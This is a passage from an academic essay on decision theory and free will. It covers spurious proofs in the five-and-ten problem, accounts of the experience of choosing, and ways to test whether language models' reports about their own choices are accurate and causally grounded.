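Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent never takes the $10, even though it looks false. The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses this kind of conditional to predict what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious". Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because a longer search lets it find the proof.

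Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so it has to divide zero by zero to work out what it would get if it took the $10. Levi's ban on assigning probabilities to one's own options would prevent this, but a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own deterministic code can't obey it, because such an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth about what that code outputs.

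People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who is sure to take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that $5 is less. Schwarz describes Jack, a poor man who can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason for him to hire it. When we evaluate an option, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have led us to choose it. Schwarz finds this puzzling, since we know that choices have causes.

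The obvious repairs all have drawbacks. For example, an agent could look for the shortest proof of what each bill leads to, then take the bill with the better result. In the simple universe above, it would take the $10. But if someone rewrites U to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict, the shortest proof is a spurious one.

A little uncertainty about its hardware often doesn't help the agent either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work for that case. Uncertainty can also lead an agent to choose for bad reasons. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand door only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects taking that door to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many harmful things, so it always takes the left-hand door without considering what is behind the right-hand one.

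Another repair forces the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what the actions lead to. This takes many similar choices, and the agent deliberately gets some of them wrong. The agent also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random, one-off theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But an applicant that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile would look untrustworthy.

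Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios. The agent could then assign a probability to getting $10 if it takes the $10, even while certain that it won't. This avoids the division by zero, but doesn't explain how the agent should arrive at the right value.

Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show a gap in the theory of how an agent works out what its actions would lead to. The gap remains even when the agent knows everything else about the world. They aren't worried that future machines will be unable to pick up the larger bill.

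### A robot that reads its own source code

Self-knowledge can also cause trouble after an agent has acted. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is program A. It believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A outputs X. If Y really was possible, as the robot had believed, then in some possible world A outputs Y given those same observations. But A's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so that world contains a contradiction, like a world in which 7 is even. Researchers who study the foundations of agency call the supposition that A outputs Y a logical counterfactual. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so it is hard to reason about such a world for long.

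Under one alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before the robot acted, it hadn't worked out what it would do, so both actions were possible as far as it could tell, and it could consider what would follow from each. Once it knows that it did X, the question of what would follow from Y no longer arises.

This makes an option's openness depend on who is considering it. A faster computer that has already worked out that A outputs X can't treat Y as possible, so it is hard for that computer to judge whether the robot chose well. A defender can reply that the computer knows more, so its view is the better one. A harder objection to answer is that the robot still compares its actions using "if" sentences. If it becomes certain of X before it finishes comparing them, it can find spurious proofs about Y, as in the five-and-ten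 problem.

The other alternative makes the robot's source code depend on its policy. If the robot had done Y, it would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it read its code. This avoids the contradiction, because A doesn't output Y in any world. But then what the robot reads before it acts depends on what it does afterwards. Its programmers would also have had to write B, so supposing that the robot did Y changes what they did in the past.

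Critics object that nothing determines which program B is. Suppose that going left has paid $10 in every round, while going right pays $5. To consider going right, the robot has to imagine being a program that would go right despite all that experience. The likeliest world containing such a program might be very different from the real one, and going right might pay $100 there. The robot would then go right in the real world and get $5 instead of $10. Defenders reply that B could be a copy of A with an exception for this one situation, so little else has to change. They also find it stranger to suppose that a program that maximises money would choose the smaller sum than to imagine being a different program.

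Other critics deny there is a problem to solve. They argue that someone who knows a vase broke can set that fact aside and ask what would have happened if it hadn't. Defenders answer that the robot can't set aside its action so easily, because it can derive X again by running A. It would have to set aside the result of that computation too, and then decide what else to keep.

One way to decide this is McCarthy's test, which cuts the robot's output wire and feeds in another signal. A still computes X and only the signal changes, so there is no contradiction. The test is harder to apply when a second robot runs the same program, because cutting one robot's wire leaves the other's signal at X, although in fact the two robots always act alike. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether a robot with such a twin should reason as if it controlled both.

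### Why there is no general shortcut to a decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that no general method can predict every decision faster than the decider makes it. He presents this as a precise version of Donald MacKay's 1960 idea that free choice involves a kind of logical indeterminacy.

In Lloyd's argument, a decider is a program that takes a yes-or-no question and answers it or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. It follows that no method can predict every decider. Real agents often face deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit T, whose silence at the deadline counts as "no". He numbers the deciders and the questions. Let f be a predictor that takes the numbers of any decider and any question, and returns the decider's answer. The argument then runs as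 follows:

1. Suppose f always finishes within the time limit.
2. Build a contrarian decider, g. To answer question number k, g uses f to find out how decider number k answers that question, and then gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also finishes within the limit. It is therefore one of the deciders that f can predict, and it has a number of its own.
4. When g receives the question with its own number, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

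So f must sometimes take longer than the limit.

This result rules out a shortcut that works for every decision, but it leaves open shortcuts for particular agents or for most of their choices. Lloyd goes too far when he concludes that a decider of this kind takes longer to simulate its decision than to make it. An agent that always takes the first door can predict itself immediately, and the agent with the log can do so with 97% confidence. Lloyd's wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos at a restaurant in Santa Fe, even though he felt that anything was possible as he studied the menu. The theorem also counts computing steps, not seconds, so a faster computer can run the same program and finish first.

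If someone tells the agent the prediction, it becomes part of the agent's input and may change the action. A contrarian agent goes right when it hears "You will go left" and left when it hears "You will go right", so nobody can tell it a true prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that it isn't always possible to predict a free agent, even with full information about it and no randomness. The contrarian is an example, at least when it hears the prediction before acting. An obliging agent does whatever it hears that it will do, so either prediction would be true if announced. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor could control such an agent by choosing which one to announce. A steady agent goes left whatever it hears, because the food is on the left. It can believe the prediction and still compare the doors before going left.

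Lloyd thinks that people feel free because they can't know their decisions until they have made them. He proposes a test of four questions that a decider asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate in principle? Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my decisions beforehand? He thinks that anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system meets the criteria, though he adds that this wouldn't make it conscious. He also concedes that someone could build a very simple machine to give those four answers whether or not they were true.

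But not knowing a result in advance doesn't make it feel open. Someone doing long division by hand doesn't know the answer until she reaches the end, yet she doesn't feel that the answer is up to her. And a diner who is certain she will order the red wine can still feel free to order the white. What the diner orders depends on what she wants, whereas the answer to the division would be the same whatever the person doing it wanted. Lloyd's theorem may help explain why a decision can surprise the person who makes it, but it doesn't explain why the decision feels up to her.

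## What the experience of choosing presents, and whether it is accurate

A woman must choose between two flats. The first is cheaper, but the second is nearer her work, and she can't tell which she prefers. While she is deciding, it seems to her that she could take either flat and that the decision is up to her. She eventually takes the second.

Philosophers use the term "agentive phenomenology" for what it is like to choose and act. Many think this experience can be inaccurate, as sight is when a straight stick looks bent in water. It is accurate if the person and the world are the way it presents them. Deery and Nahmias (2023) explain in *The Experience of Free Agency* that if choices feel undetermined, and no choice is undetermined in the right way, then people are under an illusion at almost every moment of their waking lives.

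Not everyone accepts that there is an experience of choosing that can be accurate or inaccurate. An itch arguably isn't about anything, so it can't be inaccurate, and the feeling of choosing might be similar. Or there may be no such feeling, only a belief that people form about themselves to make sense of their behaviour. The accounts that follow assume that the experience has content, but disagree about what it is.

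### Alternatives, source and purpose

In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan separates several parts of the experience of acting. One is the experience of being the source of the act. When someone raises a hand and makes a fist, it seems to her that she herself moves the hand. She doesn't feel a wish for the hand to rise and then find that it happens to rise, nor does she feel the wish push the hand up as one billiard ball pushes another.

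She also experiences herself as acting for a purpose, often without having deliberated. Someone who takes out her keys and unlocks her office door has a sense of doing it to get in. A player in a fast game of football may have this sense but be unable to say afterwards what the purpose was.

Finally, it seems to her that she could do something else. Horgan thinks she has this experience even when a gunman demands her wallet, because she still feels that she could refuse, however foolish that would be. She does not have it when a door swings shut and knocks her arm forward.

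A person's own mental state can cause a movement without her experiencing herself as its source. In the *Pink Panther* films, Inspector Clouseau's boss gets so exasperated that his eye twitches, but he doesn't experience the twitch as something he does. A person can perhaps also experience herself as the source of a choice without having alternatives. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2026), a literature review, describes the philosopher Derk Pereboom's view that an agent who can't do otherwise may still experience her own character as helping to produce her intention. So the woman might be right that she was the source of her choice and that she chose the flat for its short commute, but wrong that she could have taken the other flat.

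### The libertarian reading

Libertarians about free will think that people have it and that it requires determinism to be false. They often say that choosing feels undetermined. John Searle asks readers to notice, during their ordinary actions, the sense that they could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". Timothy O'Connor describes deciding to go for a walk on an autumn evening. It seems to him that his reasons leave several possibilities open, and that he brings about the decision himself without anything earlier having fixed it.

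On this reading, the woman's experience is accurate only if she could have taken the first flat with the same past, the same laws of nature and the same thoughts and desires up to the moment she chose. She, and not chance, must also have settled which flat she took. If determinism is true, she is wrong about her alternatives and about being the source in O'Connor's sense, though she may still be right about her purpose.

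*The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) compares libertarians' introspective descriptions of choosing with those of other philosophers. Adolf Grünbaum finds only the feeling that he could have acted otherwise if a different motive had prevailed. John Stuart Mill says that when we imagine having acted differently, we always imagine having known or wanted something different. Grünbaum and Mill are compatibilists about the experience, meaning they think it could be accurate even if determinism is true. On their view, the woman's experience is accurate if she would have taken the first flat had she cared more about the rent.

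Libertarians about free will tend to assume that everyone who examines their own experience of choosing will find what libertarians find. Keith Lehrer writes that he can't believe other people's experience differs from his. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that philosophers on both sides of the free will debate find what their theories lead them to expect.

### Horgan on the limits of introspection

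Horgan thinks that looking inward can't settle the matter. Consider two claims that the woman might make:

1. Her experience does not present her choice as determined.
2. Her experience presents her choice as not determined.

She can confirm by paying attention to her experience that it doesn't show prior causes of her choice, but it doesn't follow that her experience shows there are none. Similarly, a photograph of the front of a house doesn't show a back garden, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. When he asks himself whether his own experience only leaves out prior causes or rules them out, he can't tell by introspection.

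He therefore turns to other evidence. People call ordinary, uncoerced choices free without first checking whether determinism is true, and friendship, blame and the law all rely on these judgements. It would be odd if the concept of a free choice required indeterminism, which nobody checks for and which may never occur. His argument about the experience of choosing starts with animals. A bear benefits from distinguishing berries it can reach by moving from a boulder that will roll downhill whatever the bear does. An experience of "I can" marks this difference, and it would be no more useful to the bear if it were accurate only in an undetermined world.

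So on his view, the woman's experience is accurate if she acted because of reasons she had and if she could have acted otherwise in a sense that determinism allows. He doesn't define that sense exactly, and he doubts that anyone could give a definition without counterexamples.

He also has to explain why so many people think that choosing feels undetermined. He points out that nobody can experience a movement both as her own action and as the effect of a prior state, because effects feel inevitable and actions don't. People can easily mistake this for the claim that no movement can be both. He adds that merely asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism makes people apply a much stricter standard for "free" than they normally do. No determined action is free by that standard, and people then mistakenly think that their experience of choosing presents them as free in that stricter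 sense.

The argument from the bear is the weakest part. Evolution leaves many useless features in place, so the fact that libertarian content is useless is only mild evidence that the experience lacks it. Horgan also mentions a third possibility, that the content of the experience is indeterminate on this point. His evidence is stronger against the libertarian reading than against this one.

Horgan and Timmons (2022) revise the account in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?* They grant that acting feels unlike one familiar kind of causation, in which one ball visibly hits another and passes on its motion. But many causal processes, including those that control digestion, never appear to anyone that way. Someone who notices that her choice doesn't feel like a collision may conclude that nothing caused it. They also claim that people can't distinguish in imagination between an experience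 of acting that leaves causes out and one that presents the act as uncaused. They count this in their favour, but it could equally support the view that the content of the experience is indeterminate.

### Illusionist compatibilism

Perhaps the experience of choosing and the judgements people base on it have different contents, as experiences and judgements of colour do. A ripe apple looks as if it has a simple red quality spread over its surface, but physicists have found no such quality. "The apple is red" is still true, because it means that the apple has some other property, such as a tendency to cause experiences of red in good light.

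Illusionist compatibilism treats choice in the same way. The woman's experience presents her as free in the libertarian sense, which nobody is, so the experience is never accurate. But her judgement, "I was free to take the first flat," is more modest. It is compatible with determinism and often true.

Someone who holds this position can accept Searle's description of choosing and still maintain that people are free. Horgan and Timmons set it out in order to reject it. One problem is that common sense doesn't distinguish these two contents, and the woman would think she was simply reporting how things had seemed to her. A bigger problem is that the experience of choosing isn't like the experience of colour. Anyone who looks at an apple can tell that redness appears to be on its surface, but people disagree about whether choices appear undetermined.

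### Deery's two accounts

Oisín Deery has defended two ways of reconciling the experience of choosing with determinism. The first supposes, for the sake of argument, that choosing does feel undetermined. Deery borrows an idea from David Chalmers, who says that an experience of red would be perfectly accurate only in "Eden", a world where apples have the simple quality they appear to have. In our world the experience can still be imperfectly accurate if the apple has whatever property normally causes experiences of red, which is why seeing a red apple differs from hallucinating one.

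Similarly, the woman's experience is perfectly accurate only if she has libertarian freedom, but it is imperfectly accurate if she has whatever property people ordinarily have when they experience themselves as free to decide. If an electrode gave her the feeling of choosing while someone else moved her hand, her experience would presumably be inaccurate in both senses. Illusionist compatibilism holds that only her judgement can be true, whereas on Deery's account her experience can be imperfectly accurate.

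In a second account, Deery denies that the experience has libertarian content and explains why it seems to. To compare the flats, the woman works out what would follow from each choice. If she chooses the first, the rent is £900 and the journey takes 50 minutes. If she chooses the second, the rent is £1,100 and the journey takes 10 minutes. She supposes each choice in turn and ignores whatever will cause her to make one or the other. In a causal model, her choice would be an exogenous variable, which means that nothing in the model determines its value. McCarthy's test, in which a machine's output wire is cut, works in much the same way.

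An agent who thinks about determinism has to put her choice, C, into a larger model, where her desires, her beliefs and the rest of the past determine its value. Only one value is possible in that model. It is compatible with the model she uses when choosing, which leaves out the causes of C. But the two seem to conflict, so she wrongly concludes that her experience of an open choice conflicts with determinism.

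On this account, both flats are open if her choosing either is consistent with what she knows, setting aside the causes of her choice. Her experience is accurate if the flats are open in this sense, which they can be even if determinism is true. Setting these causes aside makes the options feel more open than ordinary ignorance would. Deery therefore disagrees with Horgan about where the mistake comes from. Horgan thinks people misinterpret an experience that contains no hint of indeterminism, while Deery thinks the way the brain generates the experience already suggests indeterminism.

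### Two flats and a sealed envelope

The table applies each account to the woman's sense that she could have taken the first flat, assuming that determinism is true.

| Account | The experience is accurate if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian reading | she could have taken either flat with everything else the same, and she settled which | Inaccurate |
| Grünbaum and Mill | she would have taken the first flat had her motives been different | Accurate |
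| Horgan | she acted for her reasons, and could have done otherwise in an everyday sense | Accurate |
| Illusionist compatibilism | she had libertarian freedom | Inaccurate, though "I could have taken the first" is true |
| Deery: two contents | perfectly, if she had libertarian freedom; imperfectly, if she had what people normally have when they feel free | Imperfectly accurate |
| Deery: causal model | both choices were consistent with what she knew, leaving aside the causes of her choice | Accurate |

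Some libertarians think people exercise free will mainly when their options are nearly equal. Peter van Inwagen argues that people have free will only on the rare occasions when it isn't obvious, even after reflection, what they ought to choose. Robert Kane suggests that the tension of such moments reflects indeterminacy in the brain. But if that indeterminacy tipped the woman towards the second flat, List's complaint about random events applies, and it is doubtful that she settled the matter.

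Near-equal options are also a problem for the compatibilist accounts. The woman's reasons explain why she took a flat, and the short commute was a reason for taking the second one. But if her reasons were evenly balanced, they don't explain why she took the second rather than the first. Her sense of acting for a purpose may be accurate while her sense of having settled which one to take is not.

That evening her sister hands her an envelope, sealed the day before, containing a note with the words "the second flat". On the libertarian reading, this does not by itself show that her experience was inaccurate. The sister may have guessed, and even if she had a long record of correct predictions, the woman might still have been able to choose differently. The envelope matters only as evidence that something had already fixed the choice.

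For Horgan, whether the woman's experience is accurate depends on how her sister knew what she would choose. If the sister knew how much the woman hates commuting, she predicted the choice from the reasons that produced it, and the experience may be entirely accurate. But if the sister relied on the fact that the woman always takes the last thing she is shown, the woman is wrong about her purpose, and perhaps about being the source of the choice, though she may still have been able to take the first flat. Experiments in which people misreport their reasons make this second possibility a serious one.

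Deery's causal-model account gives the simplest answer. At ten to five, both choices were consistent with what the woman knew, and nothing her sister knew could change that. His two-content account has more difficulty. If a habit of taking the last thing one sees normally lay behind the feeling of choosing freely, the feeling would be imperfectly accurate whenever the habit operated. Deery can reply that the property behind the feeling must come close enough to playing the role that libertarian freedom would play in a world that had it. A mere habit probably doesn't, but it is hard to say how close the property must come.

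### What people say about choosing

Philosophers describe the experience of choosing in conflicting ways, so several researchers have asked non-philosophers about it. In a short questionnaire, Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates who hadn't yet studied free will to imagine having made a tough decision and thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." The students then picked what they would mean by that. Most (62%) chose the statement that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as a thought or a desire. Another 35% said they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither.

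The same researchers also asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing among three apartments. The participants said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and nobody mentioned a self that settled an otherwise open choice. This method comes closest to recording the experience as it happens. But people rarely remark on what is always there, and the participants found the choice fairly easy.

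Two older studies suggest that people feel less free or less in control when their options seem about equal. In a 1927 study that Nahmias and colleagues describe, Honoria Wells and five other trained observers repeatedly chose which of two liquids to drink, from a set of eight, and reported on the experience. They felt less in control when the liquids were about equally appealing or equally nasty, and one reported "a great feeling of impotence". In surveys that Malcolm Westcott published in 1988, people rated how free they felt in seven kinds of situation, and they felt least free when choosing between two important and apparently equal options. These results are awkward for libertarians who treat such choices as the clearest examples of free will, although a choice can feel unpleasant and still feel undetermined.

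Later experiments by Deery, Matthew Bedke and Shaun Nichols (2013), which Honma and colleagues review, suggest the opposite. Participants either imagined choosing between two charities or made the choice with real money. Those who agreed that it felt as if they could choose either one then read an explanation of determinism, called "causal completeness", and had to pass a short test on it. Finally, they rated their agreement, from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely), with the claim that if causal completeness is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. The mean was 5.60 among the 35 people who had imagined the choice and 5.78 among the 37 who had made it for real.

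Another of their experiments tested whether people who report feeling able to choose simply mean that they don't know what will happen. Participants pressed one of two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. The 41 who had reported feeling able to press either button mostly thought that this conflicted with determinism (mean 5.34). Another 38, who had reported not knowing which button paid the bonus, mostly thought that this did not conflict with determinism (mean 2.66). The experimenters took this as evidence that feeling able to choose is different from being uncertain.

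Almost every part of these questionnaires is open to dispute. A libertarian can reply that the undergraduates who said something would have had to be different meant something under their own control, such as how much weight to give a reason. The questionnaire also asked what they meant by a sentence, and their answers may depend more on how they use "could" than on what choosing is like. It also didn't check that they understood the difference between the two answers.

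The later experiments did include a check, but people may pass a true-or-false test without understanding determinism. In a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, participants who had passed a basic test rated further statements. In one group, about 95% agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do in a deterministic world, which doesn't follow from determinism. In a separate group, about two thirds treated the deterministic story as if some events in it were not determined. A participant who makes the first mistake has an obvious reason to say that determinism would rule out choosing differently.

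Honma and colleagues add that explaining determinism first may change how participants remember their experience, as Horgan's account of shifting standards would predict. Compatibilists such as Deery think that a chooser is uncertain about which option she will pick, not about which one pays. Honma and colleagues point out that the button experiment didn't test this view, because participants answered a question about the bonus.

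The charity question has a more basic problem. It asks what would follow if determinism were true, which people could answer by reasoning about determinism without consulting their experience. Also, none of these questionnaires asked about being the source of a choice. The results are good evidence that the wording of a question can lead people towards either description. Honma and colleagues also suggest that experiences may really differ between people, or between one person's decisions, in which case no single account would fit them all.

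### Byrnes's Active Self

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, asks in his essay series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024) why a brain would come to represent itself as something that chooses. He suggests that the cortex constantly learns to predict what comes next, including its own thoughts and the actions that follow them. To do so, it builds a model of itself, much as it builds models of cups and dogs.

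He thinks that in most people this model contains an "Active Self" that wants things, directs attention and causes decisions. In fact, thoughts of possible actions come to mind, other parts of the brain mark them as more or less appealing, and a sufficiently appealing thought leads to action. The learning process can't observe everything that makes a thought appealing, so its predictions always leave something unexplained. The model attributes the unexplained part to the Active Self, which therefore seems to act without any prior cause. On this view, the woman's sense of having settled on the second flat is her brain's simplified account of how it reached the decision. That account is partly accurate, because her wants do affect what she does, but nothing in her brain makes choices without being caused to.

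Byrnes supports the proposal with cases in which the model seems to differ, such as trance and the experience of people who report, after long meditation, that actions happen without anyone doing them. If these people still make ordinary decisions, the Active Self can't be necessary for making decisions.

Byrnes's claim that the sense of being the source of one's actions is a learned model would be less likely if infants had the full sense before they had any chance to learn it, or if it were the same in everyone whatever their upbringing. His proposal also implies that the sense of spontaneity depends on failures of prediction, so it should fade as people get better at predicting their own decisions. The older studies give some reason to doubt this, because people seem to feel most in control when they know what they want, which is presumably also when they can best predict what they will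 do. Byrnes could answer that feeling in control differs from feeling spontaneous. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants about both feelings and have them predict their choices beforehand.

Byrnes's proposal is also close to Deery's causal model, since in both, the brain represents a choice without representing what causes it. Deery treats this as just an omission, like roads left off a map, whereas for Byrnes the causal chain seems to begin with the Active Self, so a cause behind it competes with it. The sealed envelope could help decide between them. If the woman learns what led her to take the second flat and her choice then feels less like her own, even though the cause worked through her own reasons, that would favour Byrnes. If the feeling doesn't change, that would favour Deery.

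## When a report of choosing is correct

Nobody knows whether a language model experiences anything when it takes one door rather than another. But if it writes "I considered both and chose left", researchers can check much of that report without answering that question, once they separate the claims in it.

An agent that says it "considered both" doors implies that both were open and that it compared them. Saying it "chose" the left one suggests that it could have gone right, hadn't decided beforehand and meant to go left. If asked why, it will usually also give a reason, such as the food behind the left door.

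| Claim | Fact it answers to | Measurement | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Menu:** "Both doors were open." | Which actions were on the menu that the agent means | Try both commands, rerun the agent, or probe for each door | The right-hand door was not on that menu |
| **Ability:** "I could have gone right." | What the agent would have done in the circumstances that "could" leaves open | Vary those circumstances and see whether it ever goes right | It goes left in all of them |
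| **Process:** "I compared them." | Whether the network weighed one door against the other, and the result settled the move | Patch in a better or worse prize behind each door | It takes the first door listed, whatever the prizes |
| **Timing:** "I hadn't decided beforehand." | Whether the choice was still unsettled at the stated time | Restart the agent from that point many times | Almost every restart goes left |
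| **Reason:** "I went left because of the food." | Whether the food's location made the difference | Move the food and change nothing else | It still goes left |
| **Authorship:** "I meant to go left." | Whether the agent's own plan or preference produced the move | Change the earlier state and see whether the move changes; check who wrote the command | Someone else typed "left", or an unlikely draw went against the plan |

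An agent with the simple rule "go towards the smell of food" goes through the left door because of the food, but it doesn't compare the doors. A network might finish comparing them while it reads the prompt. If it then reported that it had compared the doors and hadn't decided when it began to write, it would be right about the comparison but wrong about when it decided.

Whether the authorship claim is correct also depends on what "I" refers to. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any language model can receive another model's conversation and continue it as its own. If a second model takes over after the move and writes "I meant to go left", it is claiming a move that it didn't make.

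Claims about a passing state also need to specify when it occurred, because asking about a state can change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as being interested or bored, in eight models, then asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. Asking moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. The ratings matched the score after the question much better than the score before it. Similarly, an agent that answers "I was torn between the doors" might be describing a state that began when someone asked.

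### Left 0.97, right 0.03

Suppose an agent's prompt contains a map showing food behind the left door. Each door's command is a single token, and the agent writes nothing before it. At a temperature of 1, its policy gives left a probability of 0.97 and right a probability of 0.03. The agent goes left and then writes its report.

A researcher tests the agent again at the same temperature. If the map shows the food on the right instead, the agent goes right with probability 0.96. If the researcher leaves the map alone but patches in the activations for a much bigger prize behind the right-hand door, that probability is 0.80. Also patching in the activations for an equally big prize on the left brings the probability of going left back above 0.9. So the move depends on how the two doors compare, which is good evidence for the process claim.

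| Claim | Reading | Temperature 1 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The interface had a command for each door | True | True |
| Menu | The policy gave each door some probability | True | False |
| Ability | It could have gone right with the same weights and prompt | True | False |
| Ability | It would have gone right if the food had been there | True | True |
| Process | It compared the doors, and this settled the move | True | True |
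| Timing | Before it wrote anything, fewer than 99% of restarts would have gone left | True | False |
| Timing | It hadn't settled on left before it read the map | True | True |
| Reason | The food's location explains why it favoured left | True | True |
| Authorship | Its own preference for left produced the move | True | True |

At temperature zero, "I could have gone right" is therefore true if it means that the agent would have gone right if the food had been there, but false if it means that a rerun might have gone differently.

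The timing claim depends on the cut-off used. In the table, the agent counts as decided once 99% of restarts go left. With a cut-off of 95%, it already counts as decided before it writes anything, at either temperature. At temperature zero, restarts can't show whether the network settled on left early or only in its last layer, so a researcher has to look at the activations.

Reruns can also easily miss an option with a small probability. If the agent has a 3% chance of going right at a temperature of 1, the chance that it never goes right in 50 reruns is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. It takes 99 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

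At a temperature of 1, the agent goes right in about three runs out of a hundred. Suppose that in one of them it writes, "I chose right because the storeroom looked more useful." The stated reason is false, because an unlikely draw made this run differ from the other 97, and nothing about the storeroom did. Whether the agent meant to go right depends again on what "I" covers. If it covers only the network, the move went against its preference. If it also covers the decoder, the whole system went right, though it is still odd to say that it meant to.

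### Accuracy and grounding

The temperature isn't part of the network's input. After the agent has gone left, the text so far is the same at either temperature, so the network computes the same scores for whatever it writes next. If it writes, "There was some chance that I would go right," that is true at a temperature of 1 and false at zero. The network has no information about which temperature was used, so if the sentence is true, it is true by luck.

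Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a self-report accurate if it matches the state it describes, and grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different report. A model may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that description, without examining its own architecture.

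General knowledge can make an agent's reports look accurate even when they aren't based on what it did. Suppose an agent compares the doors on 90 visits out of 100 and takes the first door out of habit on the other 10. If it always writes "I compared them", it is right 90% of the time but wrong on all 10 visits that would show whether its reports depend on what it did.

A report can also depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then reran the test with a vector for "bread" added to the activations from before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and adding the vector after the answer had no similar effect. The model's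 claim that it meant to say the word depended partly on an earlier state, but Lindsey had supplied both the state and the word.

To test for grounding, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, do this with simple quantities, such as the activation of one neuron. They first compare a model's reports with the neuron's natural values. Then they overwrite the value during a run and check whether the model reports the new one. Models trained only on natural values often passed the first test but failed the second. Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass", meaning that the report comes from something correlated with the neuron rather than from the neuron itself. They require a model to pass both tests, because one that passes only the second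 may be detecting the interference without being able to read natural values.

An agent could, in the same way, report how good the right-hand door seemed without using its own evaluation. The map shows that the door leads to a storeroom, and anyone can guess that a hungry agent would rate a storeroom low. To rule this out, the researcher would have to raise the agent's internal value for the door without changing the map.

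A successful probe doesn't show that a model's report is grounded either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. So a model may carry information about an option it didn't take and still report it incorrectly.

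Lindsey adds two conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. First, the state must influence the report internally, without passing through text the model has already written. This excludes an agent that reads "the left door looks promising" in its own chain of thought and concludes that it was leaning left. Second, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it is likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is accurate and depends on the state, but the model may have had no information about that state until it finished the sentence. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets the second condition.

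### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about what introspection requires beyond accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan consider a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that connects the state to the report. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They conclude that it was imitating what human writers say.

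They accept a different case, in which they asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style, and the model inferred the temperature from the style.

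Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a counterexample. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, and her fever caused the reading, but she hasn't introspected. Comșa and Shanahan could answer that people may also know their own minds by inference, using the same methods they use on others. That may be true of people, but if an agent infers its decision process from its transcript, a researcher learns nothing from its report that they couldn't learn from the transcript.

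*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't count as introspection, because any capable model can work it out. Neither does "I am GPT-4o", which is probably in the training data or the prompt. In the paper's experiments, models were mostly better at predicting simple features of their own answers, such as the second letter, than other models trained on examples of those answers.

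Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model can predict itself better than an outsider can through self-simulation, a mechanism that Binder and colleagues also suggest. If someone asks the agent which door it would take, it can process the map just as it would at the junction and answer "left". It may beat any outsider, since no outsider has the same weights, but it doesn't need to represent its own states to do so. Defining introspection by this advantage can also exclude too much. If a better outsider matches the model's predictions, the model no longer counts as introspecting, although nothing inside it has changed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how closely two models' internal predictions agree, because an outsider that resembles the model is harder to beat.

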